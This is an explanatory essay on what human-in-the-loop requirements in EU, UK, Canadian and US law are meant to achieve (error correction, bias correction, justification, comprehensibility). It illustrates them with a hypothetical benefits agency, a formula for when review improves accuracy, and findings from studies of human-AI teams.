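# What human-in-the-loop requirements in AI law are for: accuracy, error correction, bias correction, justification and comprehensibility

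## What is a human-in-the-loop requirement, and what can it be for?

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a legal rule that a person must take part in a decision made with software, or must be able to change it. The European Union's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both contain such rules. The phrase is older than these laws, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to separate fields. In aviation, the human in the loop is a user who must prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, it is someone who must authorise a consequential action; and in machine learning, it is someone whose responses help to train the model further. Using the phrase in a law therefore does not settle which of these roles the person should have.

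A hypothetical benefits agency uses software to check 10,000 claims for fraud. The software gets 9,000 right, wrongly flags 600 honest claims and misses 400 fraudulent ones. The legislature then passes a law requiring a person to review the software's output. What is that person there to do?

A reviewer who must correct wrong outputs needs the claimant's file, time to read it and the power to reverse the software's finding. The reviewer may also need access to claims that the software passed, because the 400 missed frauds are not among the flagged claims. The requirements differ if the job is to give claimants reasons. The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that a person who must justify a decision needs insight into how the machine made it, but not the ability to change it. If the agency mainly wants somebody to blame when a refusal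 turns out to be wrong, the official needs no powers.

Lawmakers seldom say which of these purposes they have in mind. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto observe in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that EU legislators consistently add people as safeguards against automation without specifying what their involvement achieves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap in proposals for human oversight generally.

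### In the loop and on the loop

A person's position in the process is separate from their purpose there. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the position by its causal effect. A person is in the loop if the process yields no decision without their contribution, and on the loop if it yields a decision by default that they can prevent, modify or override. Baum and Laux place the line between the two at levels 5 and 6 of the automation scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, where it appears as just another step. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts.

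If no refusal at the benefits agency takes effect until an official signs it, the official is a gate, even if signing becomes routine. The official is a switch if refusals go out after two days unless stopped. When the official falls behind, a gate leaves claims undecided and keeps honest claimants waiting along with everyone else, while a switch lets the 600 wrong flags become wrong refusals.

Timing also matters. A person who can act before an output takes effect can protect the current claimant from an error. Under Baum and Laux's scheme, someone who reads a weekly log is also on the loop, but can change only how the software treats later claims, for instance by having engineers retrain it.

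Crootof and colleagues define "in the loop" more broadly, to include anyone who takes part in an individual decision made with an algorithm. This covers people whom others would call "on the loop", as well as people who can do nothing useful in their role. They chose this definition because it matches how lawmakers tend to think. The legal label is just as broad, so a "human-in-the-loop requirement" may call for a gate or a switch. On their own, "in the loop" and "on the loop" keep the narrower senses that Baum and Laux give them.

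"Human oversight", the AI Act's term, also requires that the human be able to do the job. Baum and Laux describe an overseer as a person on the loop who has been systematically prepared for the task and can consciously monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. An official who clicks "approve" on every refusal without reading it is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. On their reading, the GDPR requires decisions to pass through a human, while the AI Act requires a human who can intervene effectively. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, similarly defines "effective" oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) as human involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. One of its examples is Poland's public employment service, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers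 into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override the result, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

One person may hold both positions, overseeing a process that cannot run unless they act. Baum and Laux warn that being part of the process can make an official lose the critical distance that oversight needs.

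Baum and Laux call the gate "constitutive" and the switch "corrective", so they use "corrective" to describe a causal position. From here on, the word refers to a goal instead. The position does not determine the goal, since an official at a gate may be there to correct errors and an official at a switch may be there only to take the blame.

### Nine roles and five goals

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why policymakers might want a person in the loop. They describe the list as illustrative and note that one person often fills several roles at once.

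| Role | What the person is there to do | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve results by correcting errors, fitting outputs to circumstances or countering bias | Reverses a wrong flag |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it fails | Handles claims by hand during a breakdown |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Writes the grounds into the refusal letter |
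| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects | Hears the claimant before refusing |
| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Answers for a wrongful refusal |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody has done something about automation | Appears in the agency's brochure as its safeguard |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Signs only as many refusals as a working day allows |
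| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | Holds a post that the agency would otherwise abolish |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Enters the claimant's papers and translates the result |

Several of these roles serve purposes other than better decisions, and a legislature may knowingly accept less accuracy to protect dignity, for example. Problems arise when the stated role is not the real one. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals who want to keep their jobs often argue that a human is needed to check for errors, and that this narrows the debate, because better software might correct the errors more cheaply.

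Of the five goals that matter most here, performance improvement, error correction and bias correction belong to the corrective role, and justification belongs to the justificatory role. Comprehensibility belongs partly to the justificatory role, because Crootof and colleagues think the person should ideally understand and explain the algorithm's grounds, and partly to the interface role, in which a person translates the system's jargon and conclusions.

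Crootof and colleagues use improved performance as a broad category that covers all corrective goals. A narrower definition is more useful. Performance improvement is the goal of having a person and software together decide more accurately, across all cases, than either would alone. Error correction is the goal of having a reviewer find and fix wrong outputs in particular cases. Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction when they rank the ways oversight can work, from taking over when a system fails, through detecting its errors, up to "synergy", which in its strongest form means that human and AI together outperform either alone.

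Error correction and performance improvement need separate names because a reviewer can correct errors and still make the overall results worse. Suppose the reviewer at the benefits agency corrects 300 of the 1,000 wrong outputs but also overturns 350 that were right. The agency ends up with 1,050 errors, more than the software would have made alone. If the reviewer overturns only 100 right outputs, the total is 800. That is better than the software alone, but it counts as performance improvement only if officials working without the software would have made more than 800 errors. The total also combines two different harms, refusing an honest claimant and paying a dishonest one. A reviewer who grows stricter to catch more of the 400 frauds will usually accuse more honest people too.

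Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and began to seize wages and tax refunds when they didn't answer. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93 percent, compared with 44 percent when a human reviewer had taken part. The gap suggests that reviewers caught many errors, although the two sets of cases may have differed from the start, and nearly half of the reviewed accusations were still wrong. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

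Situational correction is a form of error correction in which an output is right for most people but wrong for a particular person because the software lacks some fact. In a medical example from Crootof and colleagues, a program estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one has to adjust the estimate. Similarly, the benefits software might count a large deposit as undeclared income when a letter in the file shows that it was a loan from the claimant's sister.

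The goal of bias correction is to have a reviewer remove unjustified differences in how groups are treated. This can conflict with error correction. Suppose a third of claimants were born abroad, but they make up 450 of the 600 honest people whom the software flags. If a reviewer clears 100 of the 600, all of them native-born, the agency's errors fall from 1,000 to 900, but the foreign-born share of the wrongly flagged rises from 75 to 90 percent. An official who reads one file at a time could easily miss this. Gaube and colleagues would therefore monitor group fairness using aggregate data from many decisions. Crootof and colleagues add that people disagree about what counts as bias, which more data cannot resolve.

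### Justification and comprehensibility

Justification means giving reasons that show why a decision was right or permissible. Comprehensibility means that the reviewer or the person affected can understand how the decision came about. People often use the word "explanation" for both. Tim Miller separated them in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), where a justification explains why a decision is good but need not describe the process that produced it. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinction in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, but for them the reasons in a justification aim to make the decision acceptable to its recipient. Acceptance alone is a risky test, because a claimant may accept a bad reason from a courteous official.

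Tajouri and colleagues work through a credit-scoring example in which a detailed explanation does not justify the decision. The model starts from a base value of 0.4. An applicant's low income adds 0.2, recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, which gives a default risk of 0.8. This is above the bank's threshold, so the loan is refused. The applicant now knows which facts drove the result, but not whether income should weigh that heavily or whether the threshold is fair.

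Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a simple, fully transparent rule for allocating donor organs. It relies on accepted medical and social factors, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. The rule cannot be justified, even though everyone can understand it. They use paracetamol as an example of the reverse. Doctors are justified in giving it because long experience shows that it relieves pain, although researchers still do not fully understand how it works.

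At the benefits agency, a rule might flag every claimant who has moved house twice in a year. That rule is easy to understand but may be a poor reason to stop someone's income. A neural network (a model whose many internal calculations are hard to describe plainly) might instead flag a claim for reasons that no one can reconstruct. If an official then checks the payroll records and finds undeclared wages, the refusal has a good justification despite the unexplained flag. Whether that is enough depends on which of the two goals the legislature had in mind.

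### The MABA-MABA trap

Much of the confidence in adding a person rests on an old way of dividing work between humans and machines. In 1951 Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what each does better. Machines were better at routine and repetitive tasks, and humans were better at improvising. Engineers came to call this kind of list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues use "the MABA-MABA trap" for the assumption that combining a person with a machine adds their strengths together without creating new problems.

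Combining software with a human reviewer can bring together the strengths of both, but whether it does depends on how they affect each other. Software treats like cases alike, faster than any office could, and a person can notice that a case is odd. Such combinations sometimes work. For a time, teams of a human and a chess program beat both human players and programs playing alone. But a reviewer who sees the software's flag before reading the file may follow it even when the file contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. Slow reviewers use up the time that the software saved, and prejudiced ones undo its consistency. People also lose skills they no longer practise. Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 how automation leaves people with the tasks that designers could not automate, and Baum and Laux stress that people must then perform these harder tasks with less practice.

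The EDPS lists the trap among common flawed assumptions about oversight and illustrates it with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing expected an automated system called MCAS to handle routine adjustments to the aircraft's stabiliser while pilots dealt with anything unusual. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Crootof and colleagues recount that investigators found a flaw in MCAS, but also that the training materials contained too little about the system and the interface did not give pilots the information they needed. Without that information, the pilots' judgement was of little use. The crashes show that competent people and a capable machine do not automatically work well together, though two cases cannot establish how often such combinations fail.

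Dekker and Woods, in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), had already proposed replacing the question of whether people or machines are better at a given task with "How do we make them get along together?" For the benefits agency, this includes practical matters such as whether the reviewer reads the file before or after seeing the flag, and what happens to an official who often disagrees with the software.

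## What reasons have lawmakers given for requiring a human?

Preambles, drafting papers and judgments record some of the reasons legislators, governments and courts have given for requiring a human. The oldest of these reasons have little to do with accuracy.

### France in 1978, Europe in 1995

In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, called SAFARI, to link state databases through a single identification number for each person. The outcry led to a commission of inquiry and then to the data protection law of 6 January 1978. Article 2 of that law barred courts from basing any decision that assessed human behaviour on an automated profile of the person. For public agencies and private firms, it barred only using such a profile as the "sole basis" of the decision, so a welfare office could use one as long as something else also entered into the decision.

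Article 1 required computing to serve every citizen and prohibited it from harming human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. These reasons concern dignity and freedom, and they apply even when a profile is perfectly accurate. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. This right supports comprehensibility and error correction, but it leaves the affected person, rather than an official, to examine and contest the result.

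A 2018 reform allowed French agencies to make fully automated decisions under certain conditions, but a human must still take part in deciding any administrative appeal. Reviewing the reform that June, the Constitutional Council ruled that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval, because the agency must be able to explain in detail how it treated the person affected. This limit was meant to keep decisions comprehensible, but it no longer applies once a human takes part, even if that human does not understand the algorithm.

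The European Commission borrowed heavily from the French Article 2 when it proposed a data protection directive in 1990. (A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own law.) The Commission wanted to protect a person's interest in "participating in the making of decisions which are of importance to him". It feared that powerful institutions would otherwise decide on the basis of a "data shadow" that the person could not influence. Its amended proposal of 1992 also contained an early description of automation bias. The Commission worried that a human decision-maker might give too much weight to the computer's result because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character".

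Article 15 of the directive, adopted in 1995, gave everyone the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right applied only if the decision had legal or other significant effects and the processing evaluated something personal, such as performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct. The article addressed the worry of 1990 much better than that of 1992. If an official made the decision but trusted the computer too much, the decision was not based "solely" on automated processing, so the right did not apply.

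### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018 and kept the word "solely". Article 22(1) gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally need a law that authorises the automated decision, and that law must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

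Recital 71 comes closest to stating reasons. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.) Its examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Under the recital, the organisation in charge should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and technical and organisational measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. The recital lists human intervention separately, as a safeguard alongside the right to express a view, to obtain an explanation and to challenge the decision. On this reading, the human is there mainly so that the person affected has someone to argue with. This may lead to a wrong decision being corrected, but the recital does not make the human responsible for finding errors across the whole caseload.

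Green (2022) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that laws covering "solely" automated decisions, read literally, do not apply if a human has even nominal involvement. Agencies may therefore have an incentive to have a human rubber-stamp decisions. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in their 2018 guidance, under which human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" to count.

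The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed the gap further on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving such a score. The applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

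The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant would then have to seek an explanation from a lender that did not know how the score was calculated, while the agency that did know would not have to give one.

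Suppose an outside company calculates fraud scores for the benefits agency, and officials refuse nearly every claim with a high score. Having an official make the final decision would probably no longer keep the score outside Article 22. But the Court did not specify how often, or on what grounds, officials must depart from a score before they are no longer drawing strongly on it.

### The AI Act

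The AI Act of June 2024 bases its rules on risk, and its Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Others are for uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits. The benefits agency's software would probably fall into this second group.

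| Clause of Article 14 | What it requires | Goal it serves most directly |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | Any |
| (2) | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after other safeguards | Error correction, and bias correction where the harm is discrimination |
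| (3) | Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | Any |
| (4)(a) | Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and deal with anomalies | Comprehensibility and error correction |
| (4)(b) | They must be able to stay aware of automation bias | Error correction |
| (4)(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly | Comprehensibility |
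| (4)(d) | They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | Error correction, including situational correction |
| (4)(e) | They must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | Resilience |
| (5) | For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it | Error correction |

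Paragraph 2 is unusual because the legislators state an aim. But the aim is broad enough to cover both a single honest claimant who loses an income and a pattern of refusals that falls mostly on the foreign-born. The only bias the article names is automation bias, a fault in the overseer. The article doesn't require anyone to check whether person and software together do better than either alone, or require the overseer to give reasons. Article 86 gives some of the people affected a right to an explanation.

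Paragraph 5 is much more concrete, requiring two people to check matches made by systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Recital 73 says this is because an incorrect match has serious consequences. If each checker would accept one false match in ten and they err independently, together they will accept only one in a hundred. They will also lose more true matches, because either can block one. If each wrongly rejects one true match in twenty, the pair will reject nearly one in ten. The protection shrinks if their mistakes are related, as they may well be when two colleagues look at the same blurred image and both know that the computer has found a match. The recital allows the system's operator to be one of the two. EU or national law may also waive the check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider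 it disproportionate, although a false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

Article 14 mainly binds providers, who must make oversight possible. Article 26 puts duties on the deployer, which in the running example is the benefits agency. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use and report if the system presents a serious risk. Police who search recorded footage for a face may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the result. Apart from that rule, neither article requires a person to look at every output. An agency could comply by having officials watch a stream of refusals and stop some of them, which would make them humans on the loop.

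None of these duties applies yet. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation also softened a general duty to promote AI literacy among staff, but it kept the competence and training duties that Article 26(2) places on deployers of high-risk systems.

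According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The benefits agency could therefore keep using old software for several years without meeting Article 26.

The same regulation also lets more organisations rely on the AI Act to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. This was previously limited to providers of high-risk systems, but now extends to providers and deployers of all AI systems if the processing is strictly necessary. The rule does not require anyone to look for bias, as Orrick observes, but it suggests that EU legislators expect organisations to find bias by testing data.

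### The attempt to recast Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR, in a separate bill that is still under negotiation. The new Article 22 would have opened by allowing decisions based solely on automated processing, but only where one of the three existing exceptions applied. The current article opens with a right not to be subject to such decisions.

The Commission's proposal would also have widened the contract exception in practice. Today, a lender that could employ clerks to assess applications may find it hard to argue that automation is "necessary" for a loan contract. Under the proposal, it would not matter that a human could have taken the decision. The stated reason was "greater legal certainty", which the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) retains. That reason matters to companies that want to know when they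 may automate, but it does not address what a human would add to the decision.

That text, the Council's first draft, dated 20 February 2026, removed the whole change to Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft*, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, welcomed the deletion and urged negotiators not to reopen the article. By April, the Council had reopened it in a second draft. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a German lobbying submission, complained that the new wording was practically the same as the current law and so missed the chance to make room for fully automated decisions.

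After the February deletion, a further draft from the Council of the EU (2026), dated 21 May, again contained a rewritten Article 22. It kept the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions and, in contract and consent cases, the right to human intervention. The recital kept part of the Commission's idea, that a company is not prevented from automating a decision just because a human could make it.

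The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Only then can Parliament and the member states negotiate a final text with the Commission. Reports of the October agreement, including White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, focus on personal data, AI training and cookies, so the May wording of Article 22 may not be the Council's final one. The 2016 text of Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

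### The United Kingdom and Canada

The United Kingdom has already relaxed its rules further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. An organisation may now take most significant decisions by software alone, as long as it informs the person, hears their objections and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

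The government justified the change by saying that organisations should be able to use automation more widely, with safeguards in place. In most cases, human review therefore now comes after the decision instead of before it. The benefits agency could refuse all 600 honest claimants who were wrongly flagged, and a reviewer would see only those who complained. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", a test that European regulators had already set out in guidance.

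Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal agencies since 2019, requires a human only for higher-stakes decisions. An agency must first rate the effect of a decision from I to IV, according to how serious, lasting and reversible it is. Software may decide alone at levels I and II. At levels III and IV, the 2021 version that Green quotes requires "specific human intervention points" during the process and a human to make the final decision. The Treasury Board has since amended the directive, most recently in June 2025, but still requires a human to make the final decision at these levels.

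The directive's declared aim is "more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable decisions", which is closer to improving performance than anything in the European texts. But this is the aim of the whole directive, which also requires testing, notice and explanations, and the Treasury Board does not claim that the human makes decisions more accurate. The scale suggests another reason for requiring a human, which is to check decisions before they take effect when a mistake would be too hard to undo on appeal.

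### American states

Health insurance has produced the most specific rules. Insurers often decide whether a treatment is "medically necessary" before paying for it, and some use software to do so. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, such software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual clinical circumstances. The software may not discriminate or rely solely on data about groups of patients.

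The legislature wrote situational correction into law by naming the facts to consider and the kind of person who must weigh them. A physician's signature alone would not have addressed the concern. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an automated process, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

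Other states have chosen different wording for the same problem. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity and to exercise independent medical judgement. Since September 2025, Texas has barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". In Nebraska, an algorithm may not be the "sole basis" of a denial. This is the French formula of 1978, and it has the same weakness, because a clinician who glances at the algorithm's result has arguably supplied a second basis.

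California's privacy agency has written broader rules on automated decisions by businesses in lending, housing, education, employment and health care. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for these decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. Consumers will receive notice and can in many cases opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision. The rules carry out Proposition 24, a 2020 ballot measure meant to give consumers more control over their personal information. They cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they do not apply to a business with a qualified reviewer who really examines the output. Involving a human is therefore partly a way for businesses to avoid regulation, as it is under GDPR Article 22. The rules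 do not cover public bodies, including benefits agencies.

Colorado's lawmakers have changed their reason for requiring human review. Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions such as hiring and lending. It also let people who received an unfavourable decision correct wrong data and appeal, with human review "if technically feasible". The legislature postponed the act's start to June 2026, then replaced the act in May 2026. The new law, Senate Bill 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027. It drops the general duty of care against discrimination but keeps notice, correction of data and human review after an unfavourable decision. Human review, which was a supporting remedy in an act aimed mainly at correcting bias, is now closer to a way of correcting errors at the request of the person affected.

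### Three kinds of requirement

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on the human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were passed or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned controversial risk assessments used in criminal justice and child welfare in the United States. Green sorted the documents by the central principle each set for the human.

The largest group of documents, 20 in all, restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means. Most follow the GDPR, but they differ in strength. Kenya and South Africa, for example, prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil permits them and gives the people affected certain protections. Twelve of the laws include a right to have a human reconsider the decision.

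Another 14 documents, including Canada's directive and all ten on the American risk assessments, stress human discretion. The maker of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, advised staff to use their professional judgement and override the score where appropriate. Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted COMPAS in sentencing in 2016, reasoning that judges keep their discretion. The human's role here was to make the software acceptable, and the court did not need evidence that judges could tell when a score was wrong.

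The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. One is a Washington State law on government use of facial recognition. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that it means input from a reviewer who can disagree with the software, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information.

These proportions are not a reliable guide to the world's laws, because Green found the documents through news stories, academic literature and searches for recent bills, and a quarter of them concern the American risk assessments. Green also sorted the documents by how they describe the human's role, not by why they require a human. Bans on solely automated decisions in two countries may therefore share a category even if one is meant to protect dignity and the other accuracy. Later laws mix the categories, since the British act and the California privacy rules both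 restrict automated decisions and define them by the quality of human involvement.

Policymakers who call for human oversight often invoke human rights and dignity, but Green found that they rarely cite research showing that oversight advances these values. When they do cite research in official documents on how people work with algorithms, they usually express doubts, especially about over-reliance on the algorithms.

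### The laws side by side

The goals in the last column are inferences from the wording and the stated reasons, except where the legislators named a goal themselves.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Stated reason | Implied goal |
|---|---|---|
| France, data protection law of 1978 (in force, much amended) | Computing must not harm human identity, rights, privacy or liberty | Dignity; comprehensibility through the right to know the reasoning |
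| Data Protection Directive, Article 15, 1995 (replaced in 2018) | People should take part in decisions about them; officials may trust computers too much | Dignity; error correction |
| GDPR, Article 22 (in force, amendment pending) | Protection from the risks of automated decisions; a chance to object and be heard | Dignity; error correction on request |
| Canada, directive of 2019 (in force, amended 2025) | Less risk, and more accurate, consistent and interpretable decisions | Error correction where harm is hard to undo; performance improvement for the directive as a whole |
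| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (apply from December 2027 or August 2028) | Fewer risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Error correction; comprehensibility for the overseer; some bias correction |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) (applies from December 2027) | Serious consequences of a false biometric match | Error correction |
| California, Senate Bill 1120 (in force since January 2025) | A clinician should weigh the patient's individual circumstances | Situational correction |
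| United Kingdom, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (automated-decision rules in force since February 2026) | Wider use of automation with safeguards | Error correction on request |
| California, privacy rules on automated decisions (businesses must comply by January 2027) | Consumer control over personal information | Individual choice; error correction on appeal |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 (applies from January 2027) | Notice and recourse after an unfavourable decision; the 2024 act had aimed at discrimination | Error correction on request |

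## Does adding a human reviewer make decisions more accurate overall?

A legislature can require that an official be able to overrule the software even if it doesn't know whether this improves decisions. Testing that means comparing the decisions the official and the software make together against those made by an alternative, and studies choose different alternatives.

### Three comparisons

Suppose that officials at the benefits agency would make 1,400 errors if they decided all 10,000 claims without software. The software alone makes 1,000 errors, and officials who review its output end up with 1,150. Using the software reduces the officials' errors by 250, but their review adds 150 errors to the number the software would make alone.

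An agency deciding whether to give its officials software can compare the accuracy of officials working with the software, as a team, to that of officials working alone. A human-in-the-loop requirement is closer to adding a reviewer where an agency already relies on software, and comparing the team with the software alone shows whether that addition improves accuracy. But a team can be more accurate than the software and still less accurate than officials working without it. The agency needs both the officials and the software only if the team is more accurate than the better of the two alone, which is the standard for performance improvement.

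Two trials in American child protection measured what an algorithm adds to human decisions, which is easily confused with what humans add to an algorithm. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which some workers could see an algorithm's assessment while deciding which reports to investigate. Access cut hospital admissions for child injuries by 21 percent. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) evaluates 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who received a risk score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. These results are strong reasons to give such workers a score, but they cannot show what the workers added to the algorithm, because both trials compared workers with the algorithm to workers without it.

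### What review repairs and what it spoils

The effect of adding a reviewer to software depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of outputs that the software gets wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the reviewer repairs, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Repaired errors then make up *e·h* of all cases. Correct outputs make up 1 − *e* of all cases, so the ones that the reviewer spoils make up (1 − *e*)·*f*. The difference is what review does to accuracy:

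**change in accuracy = e·h − (1 − e)·f**

For the agency's 10,000 claims, this gives:

| Software's error rate (*e*) | Errors repaired (*h*) | Correct outputs overturned (*f*) | Cases repaired | Cases spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 400 | 450 | 1,050 |
| 10% | 40% | 3% | 400 | 270 | 870 |
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 200 | 285 | 585 |

The reviewer in the first row catches two in five of the software's errors and leaves 95 percent of its correct outputs alone. This reviewer still adds a net 50 errors, because the software produces nine correct outputs for every wrong one, and 5 percent of the correct outputs is more than two-fifths of the wrong ones. The slightly more careful reviewer in the second row removes a net 130 errors. In the third row, the agency keeps the second row's reviewer but buys better software, which makes only 500 errors, and the reviewer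 adds a net 85.

Review leaves accuracy unchanged when *h/f* equals (1 − *e*)/*e*. To improve on software that is wrong 10 percent of the time, a reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. The threshold rises to 19 times at an error rate of 5 percent and 99 times at 1 percent. The reviewer who overturns 40 percent of wrong outputs and 3 percent of correct ones has a ratio of about 13, which improves accuracy only if the software's error rate is above roughly 7 percent. At an error rate of 1 percent, the same reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about four in a thousand correct outputs to improve accuracy.

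When the software's finding is a yes or no, review helps if more than half of the overrides are right. In the second row 400 of 670 overrides are right, and in the third only 200 of 485. The number of overrides alone does not show whether review helps.

The calculation assumes that *h* and *f* stay the same when the software changes, but they may change too. A reviewer who learns that the software is usually right may overturn fewer correct outputs but also look less carefully for wrong ones. The errors left after an upgrade may also be the hardest for people to find, or they may depend on facts the software doesn't have, in which case a reviewer could find a larger share of them. The formula also gives wrong refusals and wrong payments the same weight, and it compares software plus a reviewer only with the software alone.

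### The average across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

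People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as benefits officials do. There was a gain in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, but it could have been due to chance.

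The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same set-up and equally accurate software for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI again 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. This hypothesis fits the formula, since skill at the task should raise *h* and lower *f*.

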